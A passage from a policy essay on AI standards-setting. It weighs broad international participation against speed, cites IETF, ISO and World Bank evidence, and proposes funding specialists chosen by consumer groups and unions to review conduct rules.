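Supporters of broad participation argue that people accept a standard more readily if they helped make it. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites the IETF's history as evidence that wide participation sustains legitimacy and adoption. But internet protocols spread around the world even though most of the people who wrote them were North American or European, which weakens the example. People will adopt a useful format whoever wrote it, but a conduct standard depends more on consent because businesses must give something up to follow it.

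The World Bank's chief economist makes a different argument in the *World Development Report 2025* (2025): "absence amounts to acquiescing to the priorities of advanced economies". This holds even if a standard spreads easily. The supplier in Malawi may have to adopt the one-minute deadline to keep its customers, whether or not it thinks the rule is fair.

Opponents of wider participation say that it causes delay. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports the view that national AI safety institutes could write standards faster than ISO and IEC, though people might see them as less legitimate. The World Bank found that each extra country on an ISO committee is associated with about three more days of work. At that rate, twenty more countries would add about two months to an information technology standard, which takes 2.3 years on average. This is only a correlation, and important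 standards may both attract more countries and take longer. Still, two months is a small delay for a conduct standard that should last for years.

A geographically narrow membership doesn't guarantee speed. IETF participants have rated the timeliness of its standards as poor for five years in a row, although more than three-quarters of them come from Europe and North America. The development of ISO 26000, a standard on social responsibility, suggests that speed depends more on the kind of participant than on the number of countries. Employers, unions and campaigners disagreed about what companies owe society and took years to reach agreement.

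Because of such disagreements, some people would leave the decision to elected governments. Voters can remove a government but not the leaders of Consumer Reports or WITNESS, whom they never elected. Galvagna (2023), in *Inclusive AI governance*, doubts that standards bodies have the expertise or legitimacy to interpret fundamental rights. A parliament has a much better claim than a committee of engineers to decide whether a retailer may charge a new mother more because she is desperate.

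Elected politicians usually don't represent their countries in standards committees. In high-income countries, most delegates to ISO and IEC committees come from companies. The World Bank's *National Standards Bodies* (2025) found that only 56% of the standards bodies surveyed in those countries are public. In low-income countries, all of the bodies surveyed are public, and their own staff make up nearly half of the delegates. Some governments also put pressure on critics. An interviewee told CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, that people who question India's AI programme face accusations of being anti-national. A government may also defend its exporters well but ignore the interests of workers.

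Paying for a few experts would help without adding dozens of voters. If each of the 247 organisations in the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026 contributed $1,000 a year, they could fund about two full-time specialists. Consumer groups and unions, including some from developing countries, should choose the specialists, so that the companies don't pick the people who review their rules. Two people couldn't follow every working group, but they could concentrate on rules about disclosure, reply deadlines and cancelled orders, where outsiders have the most to lose. The drafters should have to answer the specialists' objections in writing before a rule becomes final.
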